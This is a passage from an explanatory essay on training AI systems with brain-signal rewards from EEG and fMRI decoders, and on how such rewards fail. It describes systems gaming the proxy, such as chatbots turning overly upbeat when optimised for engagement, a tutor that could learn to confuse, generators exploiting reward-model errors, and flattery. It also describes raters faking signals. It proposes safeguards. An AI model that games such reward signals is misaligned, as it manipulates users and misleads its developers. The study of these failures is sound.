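Beta waves tend to get stronger with mental effort, and alpha and theta waves with relaxation or tiredness. The software scales the index to the person's range, averages it over the last 15 seconds of reading and adds it to the next question sent to GPT-4-turbo. The model adapts to the index by following instructions in a standing prompt, without being trained.

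The analysis covered 24 people, who spent 20 minutes with NeuroChat on one topic and 20 minutes with an ordinary chatbot on another. The topics were *Tyrannosaurus rex* and the Taiping Rebellion. Measured engagement was 0.19 standard deviations higher with NeuroChat, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063). The difference rose to 0.22 and became significant (p = 0.029) after the researchers accounted for session order. In interviews, 14 people described NeuroChat as more lifelike, creative and engaging.

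Learning did not differ significantly with and without NeuroChat. Average quiz scores were 61.0% with it and 60.7% without it, and average essay scores were 18.3 and 17.7 points. Baradari and colleagues point out that one short session may be too little to show a benefit. Still, a developer who measured only engagement would have concluded that NeuroChat worked better.

The EEG may not have caused the higher engagement. NeuroChat's prompt also suggested analogies, examples and Socratic questions, which could make a chatbot more engaging without any brain data. Giving NeuroChat another person's engagement scores would test this.

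During the system's development, early prompts asked the model to optimise for engagement, and its replies often became "overly casual and upbeat". The researchers got better teaching when they described the score as a measure of cognitive load instead. But a high score can still mean confusion or overload. They cite a study in which the medical students who were struggling showed the highest engagement. A tutor trained to maximise the score might therefore learn to be confusing.

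### Pictures made for a brain region

In 2019, teams of neuroscientists led by Bashivan, Ponce and Walker optimised images to drive neurons in animals, using invasive recordings. The method now also works in people, using fMRI. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) reports images synthesised for five visual regions. In both people tested, the images had the intended effect in four of the five. Images designed from the average predicted response of four people also drove the chosen regions across individuals.

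In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) targeted the amygdala, which is outside the visual system. They started with photographs predicted to have almost no effect on it and used a search to change them in ways that raised the predicted response. The pictures turned into emotional faces, many with wide smiles and visible teeth. When six new people viewed them in a scanner, their amygdalas responded more to these pictures than to the original photographs.

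The search had therefore found pictures that changed actual brain responses, as well as the model's predictions of them. But an image generator rewarded in this way would put grinning faces everywhere, even in a picture of a kitchen, which a face doesn't improve. Chen and colleagues also found that the pictures became very similar in content late in the search. To keep some variety, they checked the pictures with a second prediction model and stopped the search once the pictures had achieved 95% of the possible change.

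The synthetic faces activated the amygdala no more strongly than the best of 72,000 ordinary photographs. A recommender could therefore exploit a brain signal just by picking from existing pictures, without inventing strange new ones.

With EEG, a search can more easily reach the target response with the wrong image. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *MindPilot* that quite different images can produce similar EEG. They used live EEG from ten people to steer an image generator towards a picture each person had memorised, and the participants rated later images as more similar to it. To make people feel happier, the researchers used ratings as the feedback instead of EEG, and average ratings rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1.

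Developers may be tempted to use predicted brain responses instead of scanning people. The model in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) predicts fMRI responses from video, sound and text, so a program could use it to test millions of outputs. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, tested whether an earlier model in the same line could predict which moments of 48 popular videos people replayed. After they removed general trends over each video, the correlation between replay and overall predicted brain activity was 0.06, about the same as for loudness (0.04). The predicted response of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex did no better than chance either.

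Viewers can replay a moment without liking it, and the model's output did not include the ventral striatum, so a value signal might still exist. But a developer who maximised this predicted activity would be optimising a measure with no demonstrated link to what viewers do.

### Can people fake their own signals?

Neurofeedback experiments suggest that people may be able to fake neural labels, which are appealing partly because an involuntary reaction seems impossible to fake. In these experiments, participants see a live measure of their own brain activity and try to change it. In *The Impact of Visual Feedback Design on Self-Regulation Performance and Learning*, Baecke, Lützkendorf and Bernarding (2026) had nine adults adjust activity in the sensorimotor cortex towards three preset levels in a single session.

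Reward regions also respond to what people choose to think about. In *Upregulation of Reward Mesolimbic Activity via fMRI-Neurofeedback Improves Vaccination Efficiency in Humans* (2024), Lubianiker, Koren and colleagues gave 34 people feedback on activity in reward regions and another 34 feedback on activity in unrelated ones. Participants tried their own mental strategies, such as remembering a trip. Activity in the ventral tegmental area, a source of dopamine in the midbrain, rose over the sessions in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The nucleus accumbens showed only a marginal advantage for the group trained on reward regions. This is weak evidence that people can control these regions precisely, but high midbrain activity went with thoughts of looking forward to something, which suggests that a rater could raise a reward signal by thinking about a holiday.

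People can learn to change a decoder's output without knowing what it measures. In *Modulating Subjective Pain Perception with Decoded MNI-space Neurofeedback* (Berman, Cushing and colleagues, 2024), 16 people watched a circle that grew when their brain activity changed in the rewarded direction, and they earned more money for a larger circle. Over three days of training, the nine people rewarded for lowering a pain decoder's output learned to do so, but the seven rewarded for raising it did not.

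Among the nine, those who lowered the output more also reported less pain afterwards, so they may have changed the experience as well as the reading. However, in *Amygdala downregulation training using fMRI neurofeedback in post-traumatic stress disorder*, 25 patients received either real or sham feedback. Those who received real feedback gained more control over the amygdala, but their symptoms did not improve significantly more than those of the sham group.

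Some neural labels would be much easier to fake. If a decoder detects whatever the viewer is looking for, as it may have done in the EEG experiment with generated faces, a paid rater could probably make certain pictures win by looking for them. A rater could also ruin a recording by clenching their jaw.

An error response within half a second is probably harder to control, and without feedback people can't tell whether they have changed it. But a system that reacts to brain signals provides that feedback. In Zhang and colleagues' image loop, users see whether a new picture appears, so over many sessions they might learn which thoughts produce one, perhaps without noticing. A neural label is harder to fake than a button press, but developers shouldn't treat it as proof of sincerity.

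### What would help?

One remedy is to penalise the system for moving far from its starting point during training. In the chatbot example, the strongest penalty gave the best answers. But *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the penalty only limits the damage and doesn't correct the score. According to *GARDO* (2025), an image generator held close to its starting point also can't discover good outputs that the original model would never produce.

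The penalty can also fail if extreme scores are too common. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) explains that a model can then gain a huge average score from a few extreme outputs while hardly drifting on average. A decoder that outputs a probability avoids this problem because its scores can't exceed 1. The raw strength of a brain response, which Donoso proposes to add to the reward, has no upper limit, and one sudden head movement could produce an enormous value. Developers who use raw signals should therefore cap them.

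*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a generator keeps changing while its reward model stays fixed, so the generator can find and exploit the reward model's mistakes. New brain recordings would show whether the latest outputs still produce the predicted response. But if bad outputs do produce that response, the recordings would only confirm their high scores. The developer therefore also has to ask the viewers what they think of the new outputs and recalibrate the decoder on their answers.

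Checking outputs against considered ratings is the best protection, because it can catch both kinds of failure. Raters should have time to read the whole answer and check its facts. They should see some of the highest-scoring outputs, where failures are most common, as well as a random sample. This costs little compared with collecting neural labels. If approval falls from 80% to 70% during training, about 290 ratings of each version give an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Before training, a developer could also search for outputs that maximise the decoder's score and ask people whether they like them.

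Flattery can raise ratings too, and people can fake a rating more easily than an EEG signal. But a rater who notices the flattery can mark the answer down, even if it still feels pleasant. The developer must also keep these ratings out of training, or the system will be optimised for them too.

The most cautious option is to use the brain signal only to decide when to ask the user for an explicit answer. A false alarm then briefly interrupts the user instead of teaching the system something false. But in the earlier example of rare bad outputs, the decoder would miss 22 of the 100 bad ones, so the user would not be asked about them. Training on the answers would gradually remove the kinds of mistake the decoder catches and leave the kinds it misses. The system should therefore also ask about a random sample of outputs, regardless of the brain signal.
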